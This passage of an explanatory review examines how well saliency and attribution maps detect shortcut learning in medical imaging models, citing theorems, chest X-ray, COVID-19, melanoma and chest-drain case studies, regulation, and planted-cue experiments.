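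Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive some randomization of a network's weights. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it. Units that were very active before randomization also tend to stay influential. By their formula, if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group has the larger contribution under random weights at most about 3 percent of the time. Randomizing one layer of a network with connections that skip layers also left its class scores strongly correlated with the originals.

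In their own comparison, they replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the gradient methods, the reverse of the order under randomization. They recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no check that a method responds to the model at all. I think this is right for auditors too, because failing the check on a fair task is a good reason to drop a method, but passing it is weak evidence that the method will reveal a shortcut.

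### How well maps find disease on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one labeled for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and one for pneumonia. A method had to locate the disease, give different maps when the network's weights were randomized, and give similar maps both for two trainings of the same network and for two different network designs. Every method failed at least one of these tests.

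To test how well the maps located disease, the team compared each one with outlines or boxes marking the diseased area. The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marked area has a higher value on the map than every pixel outside it.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
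| Average of the marked areas in earlier images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row is the same guess for every patient. Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions, significantly beat it, yet XRAI failed the randomization test on both collections. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, contrary to the 2018 result, and the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues set their own pass mark, which required that randomizing the network change a map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Whether a method passes evidently depends on the images and the pass mark as well as on the method.

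Comparing attribution maps with radiologists' outlines is a more demanding test. On CheXpert, another large public collection, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined them independently as a human benchmark. GradCAM was generally the best of seven attribution methods, but its overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 24 percent worse than the benchmark's, and its highest-scoring point fell inside the outline 29 percent less often. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 percent. GradCAM beat the benchmark on overlap for two findings. It generally did worse on small or irregular shapes and better when the classifier was more confident.

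Three-dimensional scans may be even harder to explain with attribution maps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist assessed 150 maps from a conventional network. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. These counts rest on one radiologist's judgment, in a paper promoting a competing design.

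All these comparisons are limited as evidence about audits because they measure whether a map matches a radiologist's judgment, while an auditor needs to know whether it shows what the model used. If a model detects pneumothorax from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, an accurate map will highlight the tube and score badly. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A method that always highlighted the part of the lung where disease is most likely would score well but never expose a shortcut. The results are a strong reason not to use maps to locate disease, but a weaker reason to distrust them as audits. They do mean that when a map misses the lesion, an auditor can't tell whether the model or the method is at fault.

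### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's output responds to small changes in the brightness of a tag. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of attribution methods, she may do no better using the scores than guessing at random.

The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

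The auditor may use any rule for turning scores into a verdict, provided the rule uses nothing else. The theorem then states that

$$\min_{f \text{ responds}} P(\text{flag } f) \;\le\; \max_{f \text{ does not respond}} P(\text{flag } f)$$

The left side is her chance of catching the responsive model that her rule handles worst, and the right side is her chance of a false alarm on the unresponsive model that it handles worst. The first can't exceed the second, so by this measure she can't do better than flipping a coin, which makes them equal.

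Two toy models show why. Both depend only on the tag's brightness $t$, with a baseline of $t = 0$ and an image at $t = 1$. Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.5 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Model B's output falls from 0 to −0.5 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then climbs steeply to 0.5 at $t = 1$. By completeness, the tag's score is 0.5 in both models. But dimming the tag from 1 to 0.9 leaves A's output unchanged and cuts B's from 0.5 to 0. The proof generalizes this example by showing that the output of a flexible enough model can vary between the baseline and the image in a way that combines any score with any behavior near the image.

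The theorem therefore applies only when the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question and the class of models is rich enough to include such bends. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and these methods give the right answer for them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that trained networks behave like model B. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attribution scores predicted which features the output was sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular implementation of Shapley values, were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image result is weaker evidence against attribution maps than it may seem, because each "feature" was a single pixel and an auditor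 worried about a tag cares about the combined effect of many pixels.

The theorem also doesn't determine how the output changes if someone deletes the tag by setting it to the baseline. In the toy example, deletion lowers both outputs by 0.5, exactly the score. The change and the score can differ when features interact. In the earlier model $f = x_1 x_2$, deleting either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, but Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of only 0.5.

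Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, an auditor can vary the feature at random $n$ times within a range $\delta$ and flag the model if the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. She never raises a false alarm, and her chance of catching a sensitive model is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

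which approaches certainty as $n$ grows. In their example with a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs catch more than 90 percent of sensitive models. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. More importantly, someone has to say which pixels to vary, so this is an intervention test for a known cue.

### Credit for features that say nothing about the label

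Even when a model does use a feature, the feature may not be a shortcut. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze an example that Stefan Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $z$ is the label, either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise unrelated to it. In an X-ray, $x_1$ might be the brightness of the joint, which depends on both disease and exposure, and $x_2$ the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on exposure. The best model, $f = x_1 - x_2 = z$, subtracts the exposure and is always right. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$, which predicts nothing on its own but improves the model, a suppressor variable.

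If a patient has the disease ($z = 1$) and the exposure adds 3, then $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the joint a score of 4 and the corner a score of −3. The auditor sees a strong response in an empty corner, much as she would if the model were relying on a tag there.

The corner can even get a larger weight than the joint. Suppose the noise in the two places is correlated instead of identical, with correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ in the joint and $s_2$ in the corner. The best weights then satisfy $w_2/w_1 = -c\,s_1/s_2$. With a correlation of 0.9 and twice as much noise in the joint as in the corner, the corner's weight is 1.8 times the size of the joint's, with the opposite sign.

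*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values among the methods that can assign importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values this can depend on how the user handles missing features. In the paper's medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A high score for a protected attribute such as sex is similarly ambiguous, because the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other features. Switching to a simpler model doesn't help, because the problem arises even in a model as simple as $x_1 - x_2$.

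Defenders can answer that attribution is supposed to show what a model uses, and this model does use the corner. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target, and an audit needs both. Covering the corner would change the output from 1 to 4, so an intervention test would flag it too, and the model might well fail at a hospital that crops its images differently. But an auditor who reports that the model has learned to predict disease from the corner is wrong about what needs fixing.

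Haufe and colleagues favor a remedy called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the joint scores 1 and the corner 0, as they should. But Pattern can also give credit to features the model ignores, which is a serious drawback for catching shortcuts. Suppose that in the two-hospital archive from the start, with half the images tagged and arthritis rates of 80 and 20 percent, the model outputs 1 for a tag and 0 otherwise, and every arthritic knee has a visible lesion. The tag's covariance with the output is 0.25 and the lesion's is 0.15, even though the model ignores lesions. Pattern would falsely reassure the auditor because the shortcut and the disease occur together.

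### Where the model looked, and why

An attribution map highlights a region of an image, and that region can contain several features. If the knee model's map highlights the joint, the model may be responding to damaged cartilage or to a surgeon's planning line drawn across it. The reader has to guess which, and a reader who hopes the model works will tend to assume it is responding to the cartilage.

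Real maps leave the same gap. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* describes a lung-scan model that its developers checked with gradient maps. The maps highlighted hazy patches and nodules in patients with COVID-19, but they highlighted the same kinds of abnormality in patients with other pneumonias. The highlighted locations therefore don't reveal what made the model choose one diagnosis over the other.

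Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 for relying on validation rather than explanations. On this view, a hospital should trust a model because it has performed well in careful tests on suitable patients, whether or not anyone can explain its answers. *To explain or not to explain?*, a discussion of clinical decision support, adds that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognize, and that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. Haufe and colleagues also note that people can manipulate explanations to show almost anything, which matters if the company selling a model supplies the maps.

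The case for validation is persuasive for individual diagnoses, where a doctor with one patient and one heat map has little to check the map against. A developer auditing a model before release is in a better position because she can compare thousands of maps and follow up anything odd with an intervention test.

Validation can also miss shortcuts. The KAIZEN paper reports that DeGrave and colleagues consider external data alone insufficient for judging whether a model is robust. If hospitals share a shortcut, a model that relies on it will pass the external test. When a model does fail, the score doesn't show why. For the newsgroup classifier, the cause became clear only from the highlighted words.

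## How shortcuts in medical image models were caught

Attribution played a smaller part in uncovering the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging. In the four cases in the table, the first clue was test scores, the origin of the data, or something people already knew or noticed about the images. Three of the four teams also made attribution maps, but none reported a map as the first clue.

| Diagnosis | Shortcut | First clue | What maps added | Confirmation |
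|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Signs of which hospital took the X-ray | Scores that differed between hospitals | Where in the image the hospital was recognizable | Retraining with altered disease rates |
| COVID-19 | Side markers, positioning | Positive and negative X-rays from different sources | The location of likely cues | Swapping markers and moving shoulders |
| Melanoma | Surgical ink | Researchers set out to test ink | Agreement with the experiment | Photographing the same lesions with and without ink |
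| Pneumothorax | Chest drains | A radiologist's look at the images and the model's errors | Nothing reported | Separate scores with and without drains |

Only the melanoma model was certainly on the market at the time.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector trained at one hospital works at another. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Its model reproduced CheXNet, a well-known research system.

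They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
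| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images but much lower on either hospital's images alone. Something helped it compare patients from different hospitals but not patients from the same hospital.

That something was the hospital itself. Radiology reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2 percent of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.5 percent of the pneumonia cases in the pool but only 20.1 percent of the X-rays without pneumonia. Suppose someone takes one X-ray of each kind and guesses that the one from Mount Sinai shows pneumonia, tossing a coin if both come from the same hospital. The chance of being right is

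$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images. The rule ignores the lungs, yet its score is higher than every score in the table for a model tested on a single hospital. They added this comparison only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

At Indiana, which supplied no training data, the pooled model's score fell to 0.815. It still did better there than either model trained on data from one hospital, so the shortcut may have inflated the internal score more than it harmed the model's performance. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95 percent confidence interval for the pooled model runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

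A model can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the test images from NIH and from Mount Sinai, and for 95.6 percent of those from Indiana.

They then tested whether differences in disease rates cause a model to use this information. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a new model on each set.

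| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates, the model scored about the same on them as at Indiana. The more the rates differed, the better the models did on the training hospitals, but this advantage disappeared at Indiana. The experiment changed the training data instead of the images, and it is the best evidence in the study. It needed no attribution map, but it doesn't show which marks in an image identify the hospital.

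To find which parts of an X-ray revealed its hospital, the team used class activation maps on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. They mapped the network that recognized hospitals, not the pneumonia detector, so the maps show which cues were available but don't prove that the detector used them. On a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells could each identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. The corners contributed most. Because so much of the image contributed, the team had to subtract the average value from each map to see any particular object. The adjusted maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark the left or right side.

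Zech also made maps for a disease detector trained only on NIH images and described them in a post called *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* For two patients with enlarged hearts, the maps correctly highlighted the heart. In one map, the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker also counted toward the diagnosis. In the other, made from an X-ray taken on a fixed machine, the area around the side marker counted against the diagnosis.

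The pneumonia maps were more worrying. The model gave one patient a 5 percent chance of pneumonia, higher than its estimate for 97.5 percent of the dataset. The lower edges of the image raised that estimate most, while two of the most suspicious areas of the right lung lowered it. Zech's explanation is that technicians bring portable machines to patients who are too sick to leave their beds, so signs of a portable machine predict disease.

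In the pneumonia case, maps contributed most by highlighting the label on portable X-rays, a cue that the comparison between hospitals could have missed. Hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, so a model that recognizes them might pass an external test. But Zech could not measure how closely portable X-rays went with disease, because the NIH archive does not record which X-rays are portable, and his post reports no test in which he removed the label.

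A network trained to distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The team reviewed the X-rays by hand and found another cue. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had distinctive text and inverted colors, with air shown as white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent), so even a model built for one hospital could have used these image differences to predict pneumonia.

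All of this was research on a simulated screening task, and no patient's diagnosis depended on the models.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020, many groups published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Developers had typically taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This made DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) suspect shortcuts before they ran any tests, according to the University of Washington's Allen School, where they worked.

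The team could not download most of the published models. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that most developers had released instructions instead of trained models. The team therefore built a representative model and many variations, eventually auditing hundreds of models. Their main training set followed the usual approach, with 408 positive images, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH as negatives.

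DeGrave and colleagues first tested the models on external X-rays, from the region of Valencia in Spain, and reported that half of the predictive performance disappeared. They then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. Those models did just as well on held-out Spanish images but also did badly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, at different times, which evidently left enough differences for the models to exploit.

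The team checked several other explanations for the fall in performance. Simpler models had the same problem, so excessive complexity was not the cause. A positive label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since figures in papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But performance still fell when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

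Only then did they use attribution maps, to find out what the shortcuts were. Their method, Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of reference images, the COVID-negative X-rays from the training data, and $\alpha$ is a random position on the line from a reference image to the image being explained. With real X-rays as references, even a black region can get a nonzero score if it differs from the same region in other patients' images. The maps stayed similar when the team took the references from the other dataset.

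Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted side markers, which differed in style between the two collections, or arrows and notes that appeared only in the images from papers. Others highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19. According to the Allen School, Janizek warned that the models might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems only become clear over many images.

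The team also wanted a method that did not depend on attribution scores. They trained a pair of generative networks, $G$ to make negative X-rays look positive and $F$ to do the reverse. During training, $G$ has to fool another network that tries to distinguish its pictures from real positive X-rays, and $F$ has to do the same for negatives. A further penalty,

$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 ,$$

measures how much an image has changed after a round trip. It discourages the networks from altering more than they need to.

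The generative networks changed the density of the lungs, a real sign of the disease. They also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the borders of the image. The networks learned from the X-rays, not from the classifiers, so their changes show how the two collections differ, which may not be what a given classifier uses. The team fed the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. The changes therefore mattered to the classifiers, but this test can't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs, because the networks had altered both.

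Editing the images by hand showed that the model relied on side markers. Researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying its odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63, dividing its odds by about 280. Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a model, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of them lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much.

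They tested positioning in a similar way. In the positive X-rays, the shoulders tended to be at the very top of the frame. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. In this example, the map highlighted the shoulder region after the move but not before it. An auditor who saw only the original map would have had no reason to suspect the shoulders, but the team had noticed them in maps of positive images.

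### Why an external test can pass a bad model

In an experiment that supported their warning about external tests, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on new hospitals' images as on familiar ones. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both the familiar and the new hospitals, a model can use it and still pass an external test.

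Suppose, with invented numbers, that technicians take 70 percent of positive X-rays from the front, because those patients are too ill to stand, and only 30 percent of negative ones. A model that detects only beam direction would have an AUC of 0.7. It would also score 0.7 at a second hospital that follows the same practice. The developer would see no drop and could conclude that the model had learned something about lungs.

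Some shortcuts probably still worked in the team's external test. They had shown that the models used patient positioning, and the difference in positioning existed in both datasets. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the models' performance, because half of it vanished at the new hospitals and some of the rest came from shortcuts that still worked there. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts. Showing that a network can recognize the direction of the beam does not show how much a COVID-19 classifier depends on it.

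The warning justifies looking inside a model that has passed an external test, which is the team's main argument for explanation methods. But maps may not find the shortcuts that also work on external data. A side marker is easy to recognize on a map, but a model could infer a patient's sex from the shape of the whole chest, and a map highlighting the chest would look normal.

It is unclear whether any of these models affected patients. The Allen School says several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, mainly because doctors had a laboratory test for COVID-19.

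### Surgical ink on an approved melanoma detector

Before removing a suspicious mole, doctors sometimes mark the skin beside it with a violet surgical marker. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified images of skin growths.

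The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles) before and after adding ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network detects, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it classifies as benign.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
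| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Adding ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Because the same lesions appear in each row, differences between patients can't explain the increase. A doctor who trusted the network might have removed dozens of harmless moles.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity because most melanomas still scored higher than most benign moles, even though the ink raised the melanoma scores of many benign moles above the threshold for a positive diagnosis. A developer who reported only AUC would have seen a small decline and might have missed how much the ink affected the diagnoses.

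Winkler and colleagues also made heat maps with the plain input gradient, and these linked the blue markings to the false alarms. The maps agreed with the experiment but did not raise the initial suspicion about the ink, which was the study's subject from the start. As with the hospital tag, an auditor would have needed images that contained the cue, and anyone who had collected marked photographs of benign moles could already run the intervention test.

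The researchers suggest that marked lesions may have been more common among the melanomas in the training images, which would explain what the network learned. The network also did better on the cropped images than on the original photographs without ink. Ink cannot explain the 17 false alarms in those originals. Cropping may have removed other distractions from the surrounding skin, or it may have helped by making the lesion fill more of the picture.

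This is the clearest of the four cases in which a model that used a shortcut reached the market. As a safeguard, Winkler and colleagues propose instructing users to keep skin markings out of images that the network will analyze.

### Chest drains

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax by letting out the trapped air. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner looked through the images of the NIH collection (ChestX-ray14) to check the labels. About 80 percent of the X-rays labeled as pneumothorax showed a drain, so most of the patients in those images had already received treatment.

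A model trained to detect pneumothorax could learn to detect the chest drain used to treat it instead of the trapped air. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined Zech's published reproduction of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and scored the two groups separately.

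| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not reported |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall score of 0.87 closely matched the published result for CheXNet, so it gave no sign of a problem. But the patients without drains are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital that used such a model in its emergency department would get the worse performance on almost every patient the model was meant to help.

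These results don't prove that the drain itself raised the model's score. Doctors may put drains into the patients with the largest and most obvious pneumothoraces, which would make those cases easier to detect. Digitally removing the drains would have settled this, but the team reports no such test. The gap between the groups is serious whatever caused it, because doctors need to know that the model is weak on untreated patients.

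External tests are poor protection against a model that detects collapsed lungs by relying on chest tubes. Zech and colleagues had already pointed out that such a model might work well at other hospitals, since doctors everywhere use the tubes to treat the condition. A saliency map might not have helped much either, because the tube runs into the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate the radiologist's discovery without attribution. They grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features, using k-means clustering, which assigns each case to the nearest of a few group centers. They then looked for groups with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the X-rays in the high-error group and 84 percent in the low-error group, a difference that a person comparing the two might well have spotted. The procedure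 is not dependable, however, because it did not usefully separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

Once someone has identified a cue like this, looking for it elsewhere takes little expertise. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned to recognize drains and labeled images from the CheXpert collection until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with drains. These labels made it possible to compare performance on cases with and without drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses drain labels for 3,709 pneumothorax images to check for the same cue in MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text. It uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features to test whether they contain a particular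 piece of information.

### Did a map ever stop a release?

None of these accounts describes an attribution map stopping a model's release. The pneumonia and pneumothorax models were research systems. The COVID-19 audit came after developers had published their models, and the melanoma network already had approval.

Developers may have used heat maps to catch shortcuts before release without publishing the results. A company that notices a suspicious marker on a heat map and retrains its model has little reason to tell anyone, while academics can publish the failure of a finished system. We therefore can't tell from the published record how often heat maps help catch shortcuts before release, but supporters of attribution audits still lack a clear published medical example of the use they recommend.

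The COVID-19 case comes closest to a successful attribution audit. The cues were common and visible, and the maps highlighted several of them without anyone naming them in advance. A developer who had made the same maps over many images before publishing could probably have found the markers. But the developer would have had to distrust a model with excellent scores. DeGrave and colleagues were suspicious because of how the data had been assembled, which anyone could have learned from the dataset descriptions without training a model.

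### What regulators ask developers to show

Regulators in Europe and the United States focus much more on how well a device performs than on which features its model uses. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and works as intended, and it requires software to perform reliably and repeatably. It does not specifically require evidence of what a model responds to in an image. The melanoma network reached the market under older rules, because the regulation did not apply until 2021.

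The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further for medical AI that needs an outside assessment. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect people's health, document the system's general logic and their main design choices, and give users enough information to interpret its output. These duties have not yet taken effect. An attribution map could support the documentation, but the Act does not require one.

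The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped write international guidelines on medical software that list sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and odds ratios as measures to report, all of which describe results. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also recommends that developers describe a model's inputs, design and features, and how they chose the features. It recommends testing on data independent of the training data and reporting results separately for relevant subgroups.

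Describing a model's features is informative when developers choose them by hand, as with a formula that uses age and blood pressure. A deep network learns its own features from pixels, so its developers can describe its inputs and design accurately without knowing that it responds to ink. Results by subgroup are more likely to expose a shortcut. They would have revealed the chest drain problem if the developers had thought to record which patients had a drain.

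## Tests with planted shortcuts

Field cases can't show how often an audit fails, so researchers plant cues. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model, and confirm that it relies on the mark. They then know which models have the flaw, what the cue looks like and where it sits in each image. They can also train a second model on unmarked images to check for false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues used this design to test whether an auditor can find a cue without being told what it is, as their hypothetical engineer with the knee X-rays would have to.

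### Tags, stripes and blur

Each of their models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-point scale, or told ten breeds of dog apart. The planted cues were a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

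A model trained on marked images might still ignore the mark, so the team measured its reliance with a "spurious score". For a cue $c$ that marks class $j$, the score is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The team estimated this score by adding the cue to unmarked images that the model did not assign to class $j$ and measuring the fraction that switched to $j$. If adding the tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as reliant on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

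This leaves out every model between 0.1 and 0.85. Auditors probably encounter many of those in practice, such as the network that used blue padding as partial evidence of an aeroplane. The experiment therefore compares heavily flawed models with nearly clean ones, which should make the auditor's job easier.

The team tested the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

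- **Known cue:** the flawed model's map of a marked image against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the flawed model's map of an unmarked image against a normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because an auditor who has only unmarked images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** a normal model's map of a marked image against the flawed model's map of it. A high score is bad, because the normal model would look guilty too.

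For the hand X-rays, the scores were as follows.

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

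All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when the image contained it. The known-cue scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 on knees and from 0.71 to 0.88 on dogs, and the stripes gave similar results. Guided Backpropagation had the best known-cue score for the tag on all three kinds of image, although its maps had barely changed when the 2018 sanity checks randomized a network's weights. It also had the worst false-alarm score on all three, probably because it tends to trace edges.

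Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms with another method, in which they compared the normal models' maps of tagged images directly with the ideal tag-only map. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, so a model that ignores the tag can still produce a map that partly suggests it uses the tag.

No method scored above 0.35 on blur for any of the three kinds of image, so even an auditor who already suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it from a map. The size of this failure is uncertain because the paper's appendix has another set of scores for the hand X-rays, under different names. In what appears to be the same comparison, the maps there match the blurred region much better (0.49 to 0.92), and the paper does not explain the difference.

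### Explanations other than maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to attribution maps. One is concept activation, in which the user collects images that contain a concept and trains a simple linear classifier to separate the model's internal activations for those images from its activations for other images. This gives a direction that represents the concept, and the method then measures how much moving along that direction raises the score of a class.

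For the hand X-rays, a radiologist labeled images of the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones. When the researchers added the tag as a concept, concept activation showed that the flawed model depended on it. The method raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps did, but it did poorly with blur. When the researchers tested only the anatomical concepts, the scores of the flawed and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so an auditor who didn't think to test for a tag would have missed it.

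One version of the method tries to remove this limitation by cutting images into segments and treating recurring segments as concepts. When the team tested this version, it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

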